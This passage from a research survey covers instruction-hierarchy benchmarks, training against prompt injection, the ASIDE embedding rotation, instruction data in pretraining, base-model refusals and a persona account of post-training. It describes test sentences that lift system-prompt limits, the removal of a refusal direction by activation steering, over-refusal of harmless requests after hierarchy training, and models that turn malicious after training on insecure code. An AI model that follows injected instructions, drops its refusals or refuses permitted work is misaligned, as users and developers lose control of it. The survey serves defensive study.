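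The trained model also refused more harmless requests in two tests that the researchers designed to provoke such refusals, one of which consisted of innocent questions about the system prompt. The researchers deliberately treated every instruction found on a web page as a conflict during training. This is a weakness when a user asks an agent to install a program by following its online manual, because the agent then has to follow instructions from a web page.

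### IHEval

OpenAI's evaluation covered only its own models and mostly concerned safety. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark of 3,538 examples in nine tasks, all scored by programs. It ranks earlier turns of the conversation below the user's current message and above tool output. In one task, the system prompt contains an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, and the user's message contains both the text and a request for a Spanish translation.

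Each task comes in three versions. One puts all the instructions in a single message, one spreads them over several sources that agree, and one makes the sources conflict. The single-message version measures how well a model can do the task itself, so that a model that is bad at finding verbs isn't mistaken for one that is bad at ranking instructions.

| Model from 2024 | Single message | Sources agree | Sources conflict |
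|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

In most errors, the model carried out the lower-ranked instruction instead of the main one. Sometimes a model blended the two, as when Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish. The wording of the instructions also affected the results, although under the hierarchy it shouldn't. On the verb task, the models' average score fell from 31.8 to 9.3 when the lower-ranked instruction included a demand to output nothing else. It rose to 37.1 when only the higher-ranked instruction included one.

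Recency had an even larger effect. In conversations where the system prompt set layout rules, the average score was 79.6 when nothing conflicted, 59.5 when an earlier exchange broke the rules, and 17.7 when the user's latest message did. Models probably learn to favor the latest message from ordinary instruction tuning. A user who gets a recipe in four steps and then writes "make it three" expects the model to follow the newer instruction. The hierarchy requires an exception when the older instruction comes from the developer.

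Stating the order of priority in the system prompt hardly helped. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 14.0 to 17.1 and lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary language tasks, safety and tool use. The large effect of prompting on GPT-4 in the SEP test doesn't contradict this, because there the researchers chose the best of several prompts for each model, and a model could answer the crow question as well as do the main task.

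### Newer training data

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published a training set for the hierarchy, described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. OpenAI had by then added a rank for developers between the system and the user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the instructions from source i, starting with the highest rank. The acceptable answers are then

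Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer belongs to both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer requires French and the user asks for a tiramisu recipe in English in exactly three steps. No answer satisfies both, so under a literal reading of the formula, the model discards the user's whole message, including the request for tiramisu. The sensible answer, a three-step recipe in French, requires applying the rule to each of the user's conditions separately. Guo and colleagues seem to intend this, since they explain that the model ignores the conflicting instructions.

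Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON. A program checks whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. Another model writes the conflicting message and revises it after seeing how GPT-5-Mini responds. The tasks are easy so that a failure is more likely to come from prioritizing the wrong instruction than from a lack of skill. In some tasks the lower-ranked request is harmless and a refusal counts as a failure, which keeps the model from earning rewards by refusing everything.

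| Measure (%) | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of priority | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| User conflicts with system | 84 | 95 |
| User conflicts with developer | 83 | 95 |
| Developer conflicts with system | 86 | 86 |
| Harmless requests, similar to training | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless requests, from another test | 91 | 90 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 71 | 66 |

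The gains carried over to tests unlike the training tasks, but not to conflicts between developer and system instructions. Chat quality declined even though the researchers mixed in other tasks to prevent it. This decline resembles the side effect of training on constraint checks alone.

Results also depend on which conflicts the training data contain. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into its goal and its constraints. They find no conflicts between two goals in existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The tiramisu translation seems to be such a conflict, since translating and writing a recipe are different goals. Adding goal-goal conflicts to the training data improved Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on a wide range of tasks unseen in training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction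 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a hierarchy of five levels, whereas earlier published methods had at most three or four.

### Learning roles or shortcuts

A model could improve on these tests without keeping track of where each instruction came from. If the text to ignore always comes from the user or a tool, the model may only learn what such text looks like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' description. They then gave it system prompts that restricted, for example, when it could offer legal advice, and added a sentence lifting the restriction. The model should follow that sentence only if it appears in the system prompt. The tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system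 prompt, while the original model refused 100% and 74%. The test is odd because the system prompt sets a limit and then lifts it, so complying isn't clearly right. Still, the tuned model responded almost the same way to both sources, unlike the original model.

To study this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no hostile text. In one, the system prompt asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The right output is "Hypothetical". The training appeared to work, but swapping the contents of the two messages barely changed the model's output. The model had apparently learned to treat some kinds of task as instructions, whichever message they were in. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this and raised the score on one separate test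 from 33% to 96%.

The model also relied on position. In the training data, the task came at the start of the system prompt. When the researchers put general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, accuracy on a simple test fell from 100% to below 50%. To rule out an effect of the remarks' content, they inserted blank tokens instead, or left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers the network receives with each token. The further the task seemed to be from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds evidence that in newer models, the internal representation of who is speaking depends partly on the style of the text, not just on its label.

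Wang and colleagues suspect that models use such shortcuts because the role tokens of a chat template are a weak signal. These tokens appear only at the edges of a message, and the tokens between them look the same in any role. The researchers propose leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. With a gap of 100 (an invented value), the user's message would start at position 109 instead of 9. They report substantial improvements from this change, and expect that patching each shortcut with more data would only expose others.

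### Rotating the supplied text

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token of the supplied text. A token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same wherever the token occurs. The network then has to work out the token's role from context. ASIDE takes the embedding's coordinates in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the supplied text:

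(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and the word "recipe" were (3, 1). In an instruction it would stay (3, 1), but in supplied text it would be rotated 90 degrees to (−1, 3), which has the same length. The rotation adds no parameters to train. The surrounding program selects which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in the supplied text can prevent the rotation.

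The rotation doesn't by itself make the network ignore anything, so the model still needs training. The researchers fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers, none designed to teach separation. They compared ASIDE with an unmodified network trained the same way, which got special tokens and a prompt explaining which part was which. ASIDE's gains in separation on SEP ranged from 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. Utility hardly changed, except that Mistral's fell somewhat on one of the two measures. An earlier method that adds a learned vector to the supplied text's embeddings gave no consistent gain.

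A further experiment supports the rotation as the cause. When the researchers left the embeddings of the probes in the supplied text unrotated, the trained model carried out the probes almost twice as often. ASIDE lowered the average failure rate on seven of eight benchmarks of deliberately hostile text and made no difference on the other.

The separation is still far from complete. Among the angles tested on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees worked best, with a separation score of 71.4%. This means the model still answered more than a quarter of the probes placed in the supplied text, counting only probes it could answer when they were placed among the instructions. The experiments cover only single exchanges with fairly small models.

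ASIDE requires supplied text to be marked in advance. An email program can mark it because the emails and the user's request arrive separately. In the tiramisu prompt, however, the user puts the instruction and the sentence to be translated in the same message. A ranking by source therefore gives both the same priority, and ASIDE cannot rotate the sentence alone unless another program first finds where it begins.

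## 2024 to 2026: base models that follow instructions before post-training

Since about 2023, base models have often learned from more than ordinary text. They still learn only by predicting the next token, but their training text may now include billions of tokens of instructions with answers. Some get in by accident when a web crawl picks up ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online. Developers also add them on purpose, usually in midtraining. Most experiments on how little training a base model needs to follow instructions therefore rest on an assumption that is now often wrong, that the model has learned only from ordinary text.

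### How much instruction data developers add

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues had used the earlier OLMo-7B as a control because its developers had not deliberately included such data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by training test models and comparing their benchmark scores, which can favour text that resembles the benchmarks even if nobody adds instruction data.

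Few developers disclose the exact share of instruction data in midtraining. Tu and colleagues report that a share of about 1% already reduces the instruction tuning needed later. They report that Llama 3's mixture was 30% new datasets and 70% the usual pretraining text, but the new datasets are not necessarily instructions.

The most detailed figures come from *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Japanese project that publishes its whole training process. It describes two models, each pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens and midtrained on 1.26 trillion. Half of the midtraining text came from the pretraining mixture and half from a new corpus, mainly instructions with answers. The table shows what the new corpus contains, calculated from each source's published size and sampling weight.

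| Source | Share of the midtraining corpus |
|---|---|
| The project's earlier collection of instructions with answers, in English and Japanese | 40% |
| Synthetic code data from NVIDIA, such as code reviews and questions about code | 25% |
| FLAN | 9% |
| Cleaned program code | 7% |
| Science and engineering questions with answers | 5% |
| Synthetic textbooks and articles | 5% |
| Other | 9% |

The first row alone amounts to about 250 billion tokens, more than 300,000 times the text in LIMA's thousand examples. Google created FLAN in 2021 to tune finished base models, but it is now part of the training data used before tuning. The two routes also overlap, because the developers had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rewrite the questions and answers in their earlier collection. The corpus therefore contains chatbot writing that did not come from web pages.

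Scores on several tests, including reading comprehension and school mathematics, rose quickly once midtraining began. The GSM8K score later fell, then recovered in post-training. The developers interpret this as temporary specialisation in the midtraining data. The pretraining corpus also draws on GSM8K, so the model had trained on this type of problem even before midtraining.

### Effects on later training

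*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that including 1% instruction data in midtraining made later reinforcement learning work better. The base model, Llama-3.2-3B, had responded badly to reinforcement learning on mathematics. It tended to give a final answer first and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers midtrained several copies on 20 billion tokens each. The data for one copy was 90% mathematical web pages and 10% questions with short worked solutions. The data for another was 89% web pages, 10% questions with solutions, and 1% general instructions with answers. All copies then went through the same reinforcement learning.

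The questions with short solutions had brought no improvement over web pages alone. With the instructions added, the model performed better after about 200 training steps, and the length of its answers grew more smoothly. With long reasoning instead of short solutions, the instructions again helped after about 150 steps, but training still became unstable and the answers too long. A few instructions with answers may lead the model to attempt the question properly more often, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that behavior. The tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the model also became better at obeying constraints.

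*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found almost no benefit from instruction data. The researchers pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, mixed in one kind of specialized data partway through, and then fine-tuned the models on several datasets. The table gives the largest model's next-token loss on unseen examples, averaged over five runs.

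| Data mixed into the web text | Then fine-tuned on | Loss without the mixture | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20% | Python programs | 2.174 | 1.888 |
| Mathematics, 12% | GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.851 |
| FLAN, 5% | LIMA | 3.316 | 3.316 |

A 0.286 drop in loss makes a typical token of unseen Python about 1.33 times as likely. Midtraining on FLAN made no measurable difference on LIMA's answers. In general, midtraining helped more when its data was closer in vocabulary to the fine-tuning data than ordinary web text was. FLAN's short labels and phrases have little in common with LIMA's long explanations. The mathematics mixture also consisted of problems with solutions, so the subject seems to matter more than the question-and-answer form.

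These results don't contradict OctoThinker's. Most of the loss on a LIMA answer comes from predicting the words that explain the topic, and a model can start answering requests without predicting those words any better. Loss was a poor guide to people's ratings of InstructGPT too. The models in the midtraining study were also very small, and none went through reinforcement learning.

### Older and newer base models

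If newer base models have practised answering questions, they should beat older ones on benchmarks without being better in other ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all listed as pretrained and none with any fine-tuning mentioned in its technical report. They fitted the regression

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation used for pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Until log C reaches the threshold c, the model scores r, the accuracy of random guessing. Above the threshold, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. The last term, ε, is noise.

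Suppose that on a test with four choices, α is 0.15, c is 22 and the logarithm is base 10. An older model trained with 10²³ operations would score 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%. If θ is 0.07, a newer model trained with the same computation would score 47%.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the regression again. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. MMLU asks questions about school and university subjects, and ARC asks school science questions. In the rows marked "ranked", the prompt did not list the options. The researchers instead took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, as T0's developers had done.

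| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, ranked | 0.8 | not given |
| ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC, ranked | 0.1 | not given |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, ranked | 1.2 | not given |

None of the gaps below two points was statistically significant. Both formats used the same questions, but newer models did better only when they had to pick from a list of options. They had apparently learned how to take a multiple-choice test, and there is no sign in these results that they had learned more facts for the same amount of computation. Memorising the test questions is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it should have helped in both formats.

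The researchers also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only some of the older models. This raised those models' scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the advantage of the newer models. Training all the older models on the same data removed the difference. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU one, because 600,000 solved problems could teach an older model mathematics as well as the form of an answer. Newer models might have learned the same mathematics from better web pages.

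Rankings of base models can therefore be misleading. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instructions, beat Llama 2 with the same amount of computation. Pythia, trained on an older collection of text, did no better than guessing. After the extra training, all three model families followed nearly the same curve.

### Abilities that seem to appear with scale

The threshold c matters for claims that an ability emerges, meaning that it is absent in small models and appears fairly suddenly in larger ones. In older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly the computation used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after training on 6,400 questions, and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, roughly the level of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A small amount of extra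 training therefore made the ability visible in models trained with about a twenty-third of the computation.

After this training, a straight line in log C also fitted the scores much better, explaining 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Other researchers had attributed sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but on MMLU the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers.

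The same problem affects claims that instruction following emerges with scale. If a large base model answers a request and a small one continues it, the small model may lack the ability, or it may only need a clearer sign that an answer should come next. If the larger model is also newer, it may have been trained on far more instructions. Such thresholds can be fragile, as FLAN's was. However, MMLU and GSM8K don't test whether a model obeys constraints. To find a real threshold for a limit such as "in exactly three steps", researchers would need to train models of different sizes equally on constraints and see which ones still fail.

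### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests before any post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The prompts marked the user and assistant turns but contained no example of a refusal. A program counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so it could miss refusals phrased differently.

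The researchers also tried activation steering, using a vector computed from harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the base models' activations raised their refusal rates above 88%. In Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, removing the vector's direction nearly stopped refusals, even when the vector came from the chat model. For these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

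Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text could have contained its refusals. The third model, LLaMA 1 with 7 billion parameters, was chosen to rule this out because its web pages all date from before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. Removing the vector's direction hardly changed how often it refused. It also generally wrote poor answers and sometimes repeated the request, which may explain some of the difference.

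Critics questioned whether the two newer models were base models in the old sense. They pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do list Qwen 1.5 among the models with instruction data in pretraining. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which could make refusals more likely by removing examples of people complying.

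LLaMA 1 is fairly good evidence that a base model can learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's output, since people also refuse requests in ordinary text. The evidence that chatbot text causes later models' polished refusals is weaker. It rests on one older model that also differs from the others in ability, and nobody in this dispute trained the same model with and without such text.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

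A cleaner test would use text from before chatbots existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. This text contains questions with answers, for example in catechisms and schoolbooks, but no conversations with an AI assistant.

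The filter for removing later documents missed some, so the model can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. These documents probably affect tests of historical knowledge more than tests of instruction following, because a few misdated books are unlikely to contain chat transcripts.

To turn the base model into a chat model, Levine and colleagues first made instruction data from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, guides to letter writing, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. A cookbook entry, for instance, can become a request for the dish with the recipe as the answer. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs in a simple chat format. Up to this point, no modern assistant had written or judged answers for the model.

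They then generated prompts for tasks such as summarising documents and continuing a conversation. The model wrote answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and direct preference optimisation made the better ones more likely. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained the model on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

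The 2.0 is the most relevant score for a clean test because it comes from before the judge influenced the model. It is low, but it doesn't show how often the model answered the request instead of continuing it, since an irrelevant answer and a second request might both get a poor rating. The rise to 3.4 shows that the model learned to get higher ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied both the training signal and the final rating. Some of the gain could come from a modern style that this judge rates highly. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles". They hope to use their own historical models as judges in future.

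Willison (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release. He considers the base model free of modern copyrighted data but not the chat model, because modern models helped to train it. He also asked the chat model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format for describing images in code. It replied that such an image "was generated in 1860" and described how the pelican sat on the saddle. The model could not have known what SVG is, but its reply still has the form of an answer. The reply also reads like an encyclopedia entry about the requested image.

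The team, which publishes as talkie-lm, also offers a modern version of its model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The team describes it as a base model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained on recent web pages. The modern model did better on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and simple work with numbers.

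These comparisons concern the base models' knowledge and skills. To measure how much modern web text contributes to instruction following, researchers could fine-tune both twins on the same old cookbooks and letter-writing manuals, then count how often each answers a new request. The published twin has had no instruction tuning, so this comparison is still missing.

In a related test, the researchers showed vintage and modern models several Python functions as solved examples and asked for a new one, with 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse, but improved slowly with more training computation. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. For one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. GPT-3 may only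 have recognised such tasks from training, but a vintage model has read almost nothing written after 1930 and can hardly be recognising Python, so it must have taken at least the notation from the prompt.

### Post-training as selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a base model already contains a rough form of the assistant. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, such as real people, fictional people and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The researchers note that the idea is older than their essay. Askell and colleagues' 14 sample conversations already relied on it.

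In a strict version of the account, each training answer is evidence about who is speaking. Bayes' rule changes the weight of each character, just as the word "Answer:" changed the weight of each kind of document in the tiramisu example. Suppose a model gives a careful assistant a weight of 0.9 and a malicious one 0.1, and that the careful assistant would put a security flaw into a program 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. Multiplying each weight by the chance of a flaw gives 0.009 and 0.05, so training on one flawed program raises the malicious character's weight to 0.05 / 0.059, or 85%. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the weights would hardly change.

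Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This mostly disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, even though the answers are the same. An instruction can therefore change what a model learns from an answer, as well as determine which answer is right.

Comparisons of activations also support the account. Patterns that represent a concept in a base model usually represent a similar concept after post-training. One direction in activation space separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This evidence suggests that a model can form a character that answers requests without chatbot transcripts, though transcripts may make that character more specific. Marks and colleagues warn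 that the comparison may be biased, because patterns carried over from pretraining could be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

One of the essay's examples uses Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released in February 2026. When given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat format, the model continued the text as part of a data file for a programming notebook instead of writing a poem. Despite its post-training, it still treated a bare request as the beginning of a document, as GPT-3 had done. Whether the model answers a request seems to depend heavily on the markers that show an assistant's turn has begun, although this is a single example.

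Other results fit less well. In one experiment, the user's message described a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and broke off before the result. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. In one version, it gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model usually gave each result about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions of text outside the Assistant's turns.

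Some mistakes are also unlike those any plausible character would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first said no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is simulating a sensible character badly, and they explain failures to count the letters in a word the same way. This may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, since any odd behaviour could count as a poor simulation. It also limits what the account can explain about constraints, because selecting a helpful character who would keep a recipe to three steps doesn't teach a model to count steps.

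The account should work best if post-training adds few new abilities, and the evidence on this is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that much more post-training could make the account less complete. Developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, but the researchers' impression, which they did not base on measurements, is that the account predicted assistants' behaviour as well as before.
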